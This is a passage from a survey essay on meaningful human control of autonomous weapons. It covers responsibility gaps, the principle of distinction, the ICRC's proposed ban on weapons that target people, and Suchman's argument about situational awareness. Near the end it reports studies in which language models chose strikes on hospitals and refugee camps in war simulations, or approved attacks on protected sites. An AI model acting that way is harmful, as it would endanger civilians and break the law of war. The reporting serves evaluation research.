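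This suggests the reply that a commander, one of the candidates in premise three, is blameworthy for choosing to launch a weapon they know to be unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. The reply works only if the commander knew, or should have known, about the risk. If the manufacturer concealed a fault, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

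In the harder case, nobody was careless. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes people who do all they reasonably can to foresee failures, and a weapon that still carries out an indiscriminate attack because of an unexpected interaction with its surroundings. This can happen even if the weapon has no mind of its own.

But ordinary weapons can also kill people without anyone being to blame. A well-made shell can veer off course, and a soldier can throw a grenade into a building after every reasonable check and kill a civilian nobody knew was there. If Sparrow's first premise means that someone must be to blame for every death, it rules out ordinary weapons too. A weaker premise, that armed forces should not choose weapons that make blameless killings much more common, avoids this problem. It would count against weapons whose errors nobody can estimate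 in advance, but much less against predictable weapons.

Another reply separates blame from the duty to answer. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people who set the rules for an AI agent owe an explanation of what it does even when they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. They are writing about software that does tasks such as handling a researcher's correspondence, but a commander who sets a weapon's limits is in a similar position. This duty would give a bereaved family someone who must explain the death but no one to blame, and Matthias's argument was about blame.

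### Wood's case against control at the moment of attack

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, objects to the way critics of autonomous weapons use the requirement. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, accepts that people should meaningfully control any weapon they use. What Wood rejects is the demand that they do so while the attack is happening, which would make the standard a "ban in disguise":

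1. A fully autonomous weapon is one that nobody guides or overrides after launch.
2. A rule that people must directly control each individual attack therefore prohibits every use of it.
3. The same rule would prohibit many anti-missile and vehicle-protection systems that few people object to.
4. People already control weapons that they cannot influence after release, including anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery.
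5. So meaningful control does not require control at the moment of attack.

Control can come instead from what Wood, following Sean Welsh, calls the "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon follows. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others come from planning. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer or a tractor, its users can keep it away from farmland or launch it at night, when farmers are indoors. They can also set it to fire only when radar, sound and ground vibration all match a tank, or switch off the vibration sensor where soft soil makes it useless. The weapon becomes more of an extension of its users' will as they rule out more outcomes in this way.

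Wood also attacks tracking directly, using the example of an office thermostat that learns what its owner finds comfortable. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has an illness that makes the cold dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to that moral reason, but the owner still controls it and has merely forgotten about the colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle while using it criminally. Wood argues that weapons do not track reasons and that international law has never required them to.

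Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer, because they apply tracking to people and machines together. The owner is the part of the system that should respond to the colleague's illness. One lapse need not mean a loss of control, because control depends on how the whole system would behave across a range of situations. The answer is weaker for a weapon that nobody can recall. After launch, the people can no longer respond to anything, so control depends entirely on how well they anticipated what the weapon would encounter.

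Other defenders say Wood is attacking a position they do not hold. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, Heather Roff writes that the original proposal never entailed physical control over a weapon. For her, human control includes the processes and rules that people create to manage war, and a weapon that does not comply with them is impermissible. This is quite close to Wood's policy loop. Wood also worries that a shell releasing several warheads might count as several attacks, but Article 36 accepted from the start that one attack may include several targets. The charge of a disguised ban fits Human Rights Watch better, which says openly that only a ban can guarantee control over individual attacks.

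Article 36 argues that another reason to keep a separate requirement is that national weapons reviews will not evaluate new weapons effectively without a specific legal duty to ensure human control.

The remaining disagreement is about how much the word "control" should rule out. Wood says that a soldier who sends out the anti-tank weapon knowing it might hit a bulldozer, and takes some precautions, still has meaningful control if it does hit one. On this view, the farmland mission could be both under control and reckless. The view is coherent, but it leaves the protection of civilians almost entirely to other rules, such as distinction, which Wood discusses separately in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). It also comes close to the British minister's assurance that somebody always sets the parameters, although Wood also requires competent users, foreseeable results,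 narrow limits on place and time, and no weapons that keep learning in the field. But there is no measure of how narrow the limits must be, which was Article 36's complaint in 2013.

Wood is more critical of some systems that keep a person in the loop. Decision-support software makes its recommendation before the person decides, and people who trust it more than themselves may stop judging at all, which Wood calls "will-offloading". An officer who plans an autonomous strike carefully may therefore have more control than an analyst who approves a list of targets one by one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably agree.

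### Cars, surgery and public offices

Neither tracking nor tracing is specific to killing, and researchers have applied the account well beyond weapons. Driverless cars are the most developed case. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) examines cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. It counts roads, traffic laws and institutions as part of the system, so designers and policy-makers can share control with the person in the driver's seat.

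Tracing can fail in automated driving much as it does in an army. A manufacturer may know the limits of its software but use the terms and conditions to shift responsibility to the driver, who accepts it and overestimates what the car can do. More recent work tries to measure control. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests whether the decisions of AI driving models respond systematically to explicit human reasons, which is close to a practical version of Nozick's test. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on how people drive with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had.

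*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) lists surgical robots among the other applications. The connection to public administration predates the debate about weapons. In a 1998 handbook chapter on public office and information technology, van den Hoven argued that people who work with a computer system have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do. This duty later became part of the case for tracing, along with a matching duty for designers to make such checks possible.

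Kozlovski mentions a Dutch system for detecting fraudulent child-benefit claims as an example of decision-support software in government. An official who acts on such a system's warning without access to its reasoning can explain why they trusted it, but not why it flagged a particular family. Benefit decisions, like the use of autonomous weapons, require someone who can explain both. The reasons a system must respond to depend on its use. A car, for example, must respond to traffic rules but doesn't need to be able to follow the law of war.

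### Whose reasons count?

Suppose an operator sees men on a screen who seem about to surrender and wants to hold fire. The commander wants the road clear before dark. The public at home wants the war to end quickly but with few deaths. A weapon cannot respond fully to all of these aims.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a weapon must track, requiring only that the reasons be human. A weapon that does not track its operator's reasons can still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks those of others, such as its designers or the legislators who regulate it.

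Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver's intention to steer right is close, while the plan to get home safely is more distant. They suggest, as a simple example, that a car should follow the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. If a driver takes the wheel and fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car would take over, because the driver's wish to steer now conflicts with the more distant aim of safety.

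This works for Lucy because nearly everyone would agree that safety matters more, but it works less well for the operator. The operator's wish to spare the men on the screen is closer to the action than the commander's plan for the road, so the rule could favour the commander. The law protecting people who surrender is more distant still, and it favours the operator. If the commander also appeals to a distant aim, such as ending the war sooner, distance alone no longer decides which side should prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

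Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, which are facts that actually count in favour of acting, rather than motivating reasons, which are what move someone to act. Veluwenkamp points to the addict, who acts on a strong motive but lacks control because they cannot respond to good reasons. On this view, the fact that the men are surrendering is a reason not to fire, whatever the commander wants.

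This is a problem for anyone who hoped that tracking would identify the responsible person. If the same fact is a reason for the operator, the commander and the designer, a weapon's response to it does not show which of them was in control. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. Someone must also still judge what the facts favour overall when they support different actions.

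Kozlovski doubts that there is always a correct judgement. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could assign a number to each consideration and calculate an answer, but Kozlovski thinks the precision would be false, because several responses may be reasonable and none of them best. Deciding how many civilian deaths are "excessive" for a given military gain looks like the same kind of problem. A programmer who enters a threshold settles the question for every later strike. Tracking and tracing do not determine whether the officer, the defence ministry or the citizens in whose name the weapon is used have the right to choose that threshold.

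## The principle of distinction and what it asks of an attacker

Whoever sets the limits of an autonomous weapon has to respect the principle of distinction, and much of the debate over whether these weapons are lawful concerns this rule. Its fullest statement is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The protocol covers wars between states, and the United States never ratified it. But customary law binds all states to the core of the same rules, including in civil wars.

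### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Five articles matter most:

- Article 48 is the basic rule. The warring parties must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military ones, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 50 defines civilians by what they are not. Anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain other fighting groups is a civilian. If there is doubt, the attacker must treat the person as a civilian.
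- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if nobody aims it at a specific military objective, if it uses a weapon that nobody can aim at one, or if it uses a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. An attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm also counts.
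- Article 41 protects enemies who are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. They may be prisoners, they may have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or they may be too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.
- Article 57 requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and they must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum.

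None of these articles forbids an attack merely because it will kill civilians. As Nathan Wood stresses in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a commander may attack knowing that civilians will die if the target is military, the commander has minimised the harm, and the harm is not excessive for the advantage gained.

### A farmer, a surrendering fighter and a soldier in jeans

Suppose an armed drone is circling over a valley, set to attack enemy fighters without further approval. It detects a farmer with a rifle. Carrying a rifle does not make him a combatant, and where the state has collapsed, civilians may need to be armed. Attacking him is prohibited unless he takes a direct part in the fighting.

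Wood thinks software could apply this rule by treating each person as a civilian until that person uses a weapon against friendly forces or protected people. Image recognition can help establish whether a person is armed and where the gun is pointing. Wood admits that a lookout, or someone who directs mortar fire by phone, also takes a direct part in hostilities and may look harmless. A cautious program would leave such people alone, so the army would miss some lawful targets and perhaps lose some of its own soldiers.

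A farmer who does fire is a harder case. He may be shooting at a wolf or a thief, and his legal status depends on why he is shooting and at whom. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is still protected from attack if he wants them for personal gain, but not if he is taking them to the enemy, and a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

The drone next finds an enemy fighter who drops his rifle in the middle of a battle. This may not be enough to protect him, since he could be reaching for a grenade, but he is protected if he also raises his hands. Wood points out that the law does not require anyone to read an enemy's mind, because the person surrendering has to make the intention clear. He says that machines can reliably recognise the usual gestures of surrender and that some existing weapons already do.

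The ICRC is less confident, because states have never agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle may also look much like a man about to raise it.

An unconscious fighter cannot signal anything, but Article 41 still protects him if an attacker "should" recognise his condition. That depends on what the attacker can see or hear. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear the screams, with a pilot who strafes it at speed. The pilot is legally expected to recognise less, because courts must judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them, a principle established in a trial of German generals after the Second World War.

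The principle is awkward for autonomous weapons because it might require the user of a weapon with poor sensors to recognise less. Wood answers that poor sensors restrict where and when a commander may use the weapon, and he would let proportionality settle doubtful cases. But the proportionality rule in Article 51 covers only harm to civilians, so it does little to protect a wounded soldier.

Finally, the drone passes over a soldier in jeans. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, and those who cannot do so must at least carry their arms openly. A soldier who breaks this rule is still a combatant, and the enemy may attack him once it knows who he is. Until then the rule about doubt protects him as it protects the farmer, whom he may closely resemble. A uniform does not prove that someone is a lawful target either, since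 military medics and chaplains wear one and may not be attacked. Wood accepts that when nobody is fighting, it will be practically impossible for a machine to tell irregular fighters from civilians, but he adds that human soldiers cannot do it either.

### What a classifier's error rate means in practice

How many mistakes a weapon makes depends heavily on where a commander uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 people in an area and 20 of them are fighters. A classifier, software that sorts what its sensors detect into categories, correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians:

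- It flags 20 × 0.95 = 19 fighters and misses one.
- It flags 980 × 0.02 = 19.6 civilians, or about 20.

About half of the people the classifier flags are therefore civilians, and a weapon that attacked everyone flagged would kill roughly as many civilians as fighters. Yet the classifier is right about 979 of the 1,000 people, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate. Because there are 49 civilians for every fighter, even a small error rate among civilians produces about as many flags as a high success rate among fighters.

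More generally, let *p* be the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the classifier finds, and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is really a fighter is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The same classifier gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are civilians |
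|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2 | About 20 | 91% |
| 20 | 19 | About 20 | 51% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 8% |

In the original example, the classifier would have to cut the share of civilians it wrongly flags twentyfold, to about one in a thousand, for 95 per cent of the people it flags to be fighters. Adding a second sensor with the original error rates would do even better if the two sensors' mistakes were unrelated. Both sensors would then flag 18 of the fighters and, on average, less than one civilian. But the mistakes may well be related, because a man carrying a long-handled hoe could fool both sensors.

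A real commander would not know these figures. The number of fighters is usually a guess, and an error rate measured in trials can change when the enemy dresses differently. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure. The table supports that objection, since no single number describes how reliable this classifier is. The table also shows why a good test result is not enough to justify using a weapon in a particular village.

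The protocol does not specify how sure an attacker must be. The ICRC interprets the rule about doubt to mean that there must be enough indications in the particular situation to warrant an attack. A flag that is wrong half the time would surely not be enough by itself.

### Does the weapon have to distinguish, or its user?

Elliot Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, argued that autonomous weapons could not meet the rule with the technology of the time. His reasoning was roughly this:

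1. To apply distinction, one has to observe and recognise people and objects, and also exercise judgement based on situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening in a particular place and time.
2. Machines may now be better than humans at observing and recognising, but their judgement is much more limited.
3. So the use of autonomous weapons in war would be unlawful.

According to Newcastle Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023), Winter similarly told a House of Lords committee in February 2023 that AI could recognise images but lacked the reasoning to tell combatants from others or to decide how much collateral damage was acceptable.

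The claim about judgement depends on what AI systems could do in 2020. They reason far better now, so the conclusion needs new evidence. Lucy Suchman argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that military rules always need interpreting in the situation, a claim that depends less on the state of technology. Human soldiers also misjudge people, and in *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) think the debate tends to play this down. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges the more general idea that machines cannot comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion.

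Wood objects to an earlier step in arguments like Winter's, the assumption that the weapon itself must distinguish soldiers from civilians. A rifle cannot do this and nobody requires it to, because the law imposes the duty on the people who use weapons. They can meet it by choosing where to use them and what to target, for example aircraft that fly much faster than any airliner. Distinction therefore limits how commanders may use autonomous weapons and will rule out some uses entirely, but in Wood's view it cannot support a blanket ban.

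This is a good reply to any argument that starts from what machines cannot understand. But the law does place one requirement on weapons themselves. It forbids those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. The ICRC says that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. It thinks an opaque weapon, or one that keeps learning after launch, would probably fail this test. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, activating it is like firing blind. An advocacy paper by the ICRC (2026) adds that AI makes weapons less predictable, particularly non-deterministic AI, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Wood replies that no weapon is perfectly predictable, and that a commander needs to ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission.

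The ICRC agrees with Wood that the duty to distinguish falls on people, but they differ over how much risk of a mistake a commander may accept. The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack that began when a person switched the weapon on. The commander must therefore make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, even if circumstances change in ways the commander could reasonably foresee. The ICRC calls it an indiscriminate attack if a commander sets a weapon to hit troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it.

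Wood considers almost the same case, an anti-tank weapon used in an area with civilian construction vehicles, and concludes that the attack could be lawful, depending on how important it is to destroy the tanks, whether the commander has a more discriminating weapon, and whether the risk to civilians is proportionate. In the farmland mission, a commander who knew that the munition could mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle could not lawfully launch it on the ICRC's reading, but might be able to on Wood's if destroying the armoured vehicles was important enough.

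Wood defends his reading with a hypothetical attack on a command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work inside, and he stipulates that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker could drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons fairly well. The drone would probably kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Since Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that the attacker would have to use the drone and that dropping the bomb would be illegal.

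One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks him out and shoots him. Wood answers that a machine cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, because it only carries out a process. The commander is the attacker, and their target is the command centre whichever weapon they choose.

This answer depends on what counts as the attack. If the whole operation is one attack on a building, the cleaner's death is collateral damage. If each shot is an attack, as the ICRC maintains, the commander has launched several attacks expecting some of them to be aimed at civilians. Wood's case is stronger on outcomes, because fewer people die. But the strength of the example depends on the building being a military objective. The village with 20 fighters among 1,000 people contains no such building, so a commander could not describe the deaths of 20 wrongly flagged civilians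 as incidental to an attack on something else.

### The ICRC's proposal to prohibit weapons that target people

The ICRC wants states to settle the matter with two new rules. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording closely follows the ban on anti-personnel mines. The other rule would restrict all remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, radars, warships and tanks. (The expert group's draft contained neither rule.)

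The phrase "by nature" excludes things that are military objectives only because of their location or current use. A bus may be a lawful target in the morning, when it is carrying soldiers to the front, but not in the afternoon, when it is taking people to work. A warship's status does not change in this way. It is also easier to tell a warship from other ships than to tell a truck borrowed by an army from one full of refugees. The ICRC counts armoured personnel carriers as military by nature, so its ban on targeting people does not appear to cover attacks on vehicles with soldiers inside.

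The case for the ban on targeting people has several steps:

1. A person's legal status depends on conduct, intentions and physical condition, and can change within seconds.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge the lawfulness of every strike before activating it, without knowing who will trigger the strike.
3. A generalised target profile cannot include all the signs that someone is protected.
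4. So in almost any realistic battle, using such a weapon against people carries a significant risk of breaking the law.

This argument applies even when no civilians are present. A commander might be certain that everyone in a trench is an enemy soldier, but some will be wounded or surrendering by the time a swarm of drones arrives. If the drones cannot recognise this, the attack could breach the separate rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

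Someone who accepts Wood's account could reply that artillery cannot recognise a wounded man either, yet armies may lawfully shell a trench. The ICRC's argument is strongest where a weapon searches for individuals one at a time, because the drone follows a particular man who may have stopped fighting, whereas shelling hits an area that soldiers hold. But this difference in how the weapon selects its victims does not necessarily mean that more wounded men die.

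The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" lawful uses of these weapons against people, and it presents both rules as additions to existing law. It can therefore accept Wood's main claim, that distinction alone does not prohibit every such weapon, and still argue that states should prohibit them all. Its reasons are partly practical, since states would find it easier to agree on a ban before armies depend on the weapons, and commanders would have less room to stretch a clear rule than a case-by-case test. But the ban would also cover the drone in Wood's example, and an army that could not send soldiers into the building might drop the bomb instead.

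### Policing

The ICRC also expects that weapons built to find and kill people would spread to police forces. Police work under human rights law, which replaces distinction with a stricter test. Officers may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort, and in proportion to the threat. Soldiers may shoot an enemy combatant because of the army he belongs to, but police may shoot a robber only if they believe that he is about to kill or seriously injure somebody and that nothing milder would stop him.

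Even a perfect classifier would not solve this problem, because a target profile describes a kind of person or thing, and in policing no kind of person is a target. The weapon would have to assess what a particular person is about to do and whether talking, waiting or arrest would be enough.

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2016 that the right to life requires a person to deliberate before using such force. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) traces how this idea entered the work of the UN Human Rights Committee, on which both Heyns and Yuval Shany served. In 2019 the committee advised states not to develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or in peace, unless it was clear that their use respected the right to life. It did not say whether any such weapon could meet that condition. The choice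 of legal regime can also be contested, for instance during an occupation or a counter-terrorism operation, so two armies might apply different rules to the same farmer with a rifle.

Shany and Shereshevsky extend the human rights argument to war. They assume that autonomous weapons will comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, but still object to them. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, although the law permitted it. An autonomous weapon would attack every lawful target it found, and nobody facing it could hope to be spared. Because the law of war does not address the loss of this choice to spare an enemy, Shany and Shereshevsky look to human rights law for a requirement of human control, though they doubt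 that states will accept it. They also concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that programming weapons to show restraint would weaken it.

Soldiers do spare people, but with many existing weapons they have no chance to. Orwell could hold his fire because he could see the man's trousers. An artillery crew several miles away could not have seen them, yet few people think this makes artillery unlawful. The commander of an autonomous weapon can also decide not to launch it, but has to decide before anyone knows who will be in its path.

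Shany and Shereshevsky exempt decision-support systems from their objection because an operator who follows the software's advice keeps the formal power to refuse. Roff and Moyes require more than that power, since someone who presses a button without understanding also has the power not to press it. The power to refuse would not be enough in policing either. An officer who approved a shot because software recommended it would not have established that the shot was necessary, even though the officer could have refused.

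## Situational awareness and the argument that machines cannot lawfully select human targets

The rules on distinction protect civilians, the wounded and anyone who surrenders, but following them requires recognising these people on the ground. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argues that no machine can do this well enough to select human targets lawfully. Suchman presented the argument to diplomats at the CCW in April 2016, in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, and restated it with few changes in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

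### Two meanings of situational awareness

Suchman uses a broad military definition of situational awareness, which Brad Dostal, an American officer, wrote for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned in 2001. It requires understanding a place's politics, culture, economy and population as well as the military facts. A patrol leader who knows that men in a certain valley fire rifles into the air at weddings, for example, has this kind of awareness.

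Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms often use a narrower model by Mica Endsley, who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. In 1995 Endsley divided awareness into three levels:

1. Perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings.
2. Comprehending what they mean for the task.
3. Projecting what they will do in the near future.

Suppose a drone crew sees a man kneeling beside a road at dawn with a long tool, and two children walking towards him. Perception is seeing the man, the tool and the children. Comprehension is working out whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a drain. Projection is estimating where the children will be when a missile lands twenty seconds later. A mistake at one level usually causes mistakes at the levels above it. Endsley also kept awareness separate from the decision, because a crew can fully understand a scene and still choose badly.

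In Endsley's model, awareness is knowledge that a person builds from information, which suggests that a machine might build it too. Suchman argues that information processing does not adequately explain awareness. In her view, which information is relevant depends on the situation, so nobody can list in advance everything a soldier might need to know.

### The argument

Suchman's reasoning, slightly condensed, runs as follows:

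1. An attack on people is lawful only if the attacker distinguishes legitimate targets from everyone else.
2. Distinguishing them takes judgement in the situation, because a rule cannot specify every circumstance in which it applies.
3. A machine can act autonomously only if its designers have specified, without ambiguity, the conditions for each action.
4. Nobody can specify the judgement that distinction requires in this way.
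5. So autonomous weapons that select human targets cannot comply with the law, and states should prohibit them.

According to Suchman, the vagueness of legal rules is not a defect, because it lets a general rule guide skilled people in circumstances its writers never imagined. But it gives a programmer very little to work from. The law defines civilians by what they are not, so software has no description to match against an image. A heat sensor can detect a human being, and a camera might detect a uniform, but many fighters do not wear one.

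Suchman argues that nobody has shown that a machine can have the situational awareness needed to select human targets lawfully. She also makes the stronger claim that, in her own view, the problem is unsolvable. New evidence can overturn the first claim fairly easily, but the second depends on what rules are and how machines use them.

### Photocopiers and missile defence

The idea that rules do not specify their own application comes from Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), a study of people struggling with a photocopier. The designers of the copier's help system had given it a plan for each copying job. The system compared the plan with what its sensors registered, such as a pressed button or an open cover. It had no access to the users' puzzled conversation. If a user's mistake happened to produce the expected reading, the system moved on to the next instruction without detecting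 the mistake.

Suchman concluded that people do not follow plans the way a program executes instructions. A canoeist may study some rapids and plan a route between the rocks, but once in the water has to respond to the current. The plan is still useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use their paddling skills.

Military rules work similarly. A commander might order soldiers not to shoot anyone who is surrendering, and add that raised hands mean surrender. But a man may raise his hands to shield his eyes or throw something. A further rule could cover those cases, but soldiers would have to interpret that rule too. At some point a soldier has to see what the man is doing without relying on another rule.

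Suchman takes a second idea from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Parnas distinguished correctness from reliability, which people often confuse. Software is correct if it does what its specification requires, but it is reliable in operation only if the specification also suits the conditions in which the software runs. For example, in 1960 an American radar station in Greenland reported a large missile attack after its signals bounced off the rising moon. The equipment had detected a real echo, but its designers had not accounted for the moon.

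Suchman argues that simulations can show that a weapon's software is correct but can never guarantee that it will be reliable in war. Such a guarantee would require repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience of actual use, and she considers neither possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. She says this was one reason the United States abandoned the missile defence plan, although its cost and the end of the Cold War surely mattered too.

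### Who has to exercise the judgement?

Hardly anyone disputes that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, or that doing so takes judgement. But Nathan Wood's point that a rifle cannot make this distinction, and does not have to, also applies here. If a commander knows that only enemy soldiers are in a trench, the commander has already made the judgement, and the weapon only needs to detect people.

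Suchman anticipates this reply. She says that cases like the trench are becoming rarer because the boundaries of combat zones are increasingly fluid, and that the reply ignores soldiers who surrender. The objection about surrender is stronger because it holds even on a clear front line. This objection is essentially the ICRC's reason for wanting to ban autonomous attacks on people.

Suchman's position has some internal tension, though. She also argues that autonomy belongs to an arrangement of people and technology, and that this arrangement should give people enough time and information to judge. On that view, it seems wrong to ask whether the machine alone has situational awareness. Her argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for fighters among civilians, because the commander cannot make the judgement beforehand.

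Designers can also specify some parts of distinction. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes a standard image-recognition program that found the Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. According to the paper, recognizing protected symbols and basic signs of surrender ranges from easy to difficult, "but not impossible".

Such a program is useful for telling a weapon when to hold fire, but a truck without a red cross is not automatically a target. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) points out that in counter-insurgency campaigns, soldiers' rules of engagement have often allowed them to attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care. These vehicles often also recovered weapons from the scene. Whether to attack one depends on the purpose of the law and local circumstances as well as the vehicle's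 markings.

### Do machines need unambiguous rules?

The premise about specification fits the photocopier well, because its designers wrote down each condition and each action. Most AI models today learn from examples instead. Nobody gives an image classifier a definition of a dog, or a language model a complete account of what "reasonable" means.

Suchman's own view of rules makes this a serious problem for her. If rules cannot specify how they should be applied, soldiers must have learned to apply them partly from examples, practice and correction. There is no obvious reason why a machine could not learn some of the same skill in a similar way.

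There is now some evidence that machines can apply a vague standard even though no designer has specified when it applies. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 26 language models 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. It also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom answered the same questions, while the others gave the ideal quantity instead. The study gave no definition of "reasonable". The models' answers differed statistically from the human ones but mostly stayed within the same range. This evidence contradicts Suchman's premise as she states it.

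But the models also gave more uniform answers than people did, and Patel and colleagues found that the models occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. *Judge AI* (2026) reports a similar tendency. When researchers gave a GPT model a case from an earlier experiment with judges, precedent appeared in 99 per cent of its explanations and policy in none, compared with 61 per cent and 16 per cent for the human judges. Suchman worries about this rigidity, although it looks more like a feature of current models than a limit on what machines can do.

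Schieman, who teaches at West Point, asks whether a weapon needs to follow rules at all, or whether its behaviour need only comply with the law, however the software arrives at it. He has some sympathy with the second view but raises two problems. A model trained on lawful attacks might learn something that merely resembles the ban on targeting civilians, and nobody could inspect the model to check. Such models also do well on cases like those in their training data but struggle with unfamiliar ones. The second problem has become somewhat less serious as models have become more general. The first remains, and it shifts the debate from whether a machine can apply an open-ended rule to how anyone could know which rule it has learned.

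Some engineers would avoid the problem by writing the rules out after all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For some attacks, the software would authorise force only if separate legal checks by several designated officers all allowed it. This would make the rules open to inspection, but it doesn't answer Suchman's question, because something still has to determine whether a clause about "hostile intent" covers the man kneeling by the road. The paper's example mission plan is for a search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

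### Tests on targeting and the law of war

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models more directly on the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models were given 322 requests for help with violations, such as attacking civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. The violations were obvious, however, so a model needed only to know the rules, not to interpret a situation.

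In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) let models choose the targets. In each of 90 crisis simulations, one model played six rival states for 14 turns. Each state chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. The states struck at least one civilian target in 5 of the 30 simulations with Gemini-2.5, about a third of the simulations with GPT-4o and 20 of the simulations with LLaMA-3.1.

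These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a run could contain about 250 actions and one bad choice was enough for it to count. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per run, and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.5. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the available actions were strikes of some kind. There was also no comparison with human players. The list of actions clearly labelled civilian targets, so the experiment is evidence of poor restraint rather than poor awareness.

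The most detailed test is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan of action. Military lawyers prepared checklists of what the law required. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92 per cent of cases where a legal constraint applied. The worst, the small model Llama-3.2-3B, complied in 31 per cent. Violations by the leading models tended to be subtle errors, such as misjudging proportionality, while the small models frequently approved attacks on hospitals without any sign of having identified them as protected.

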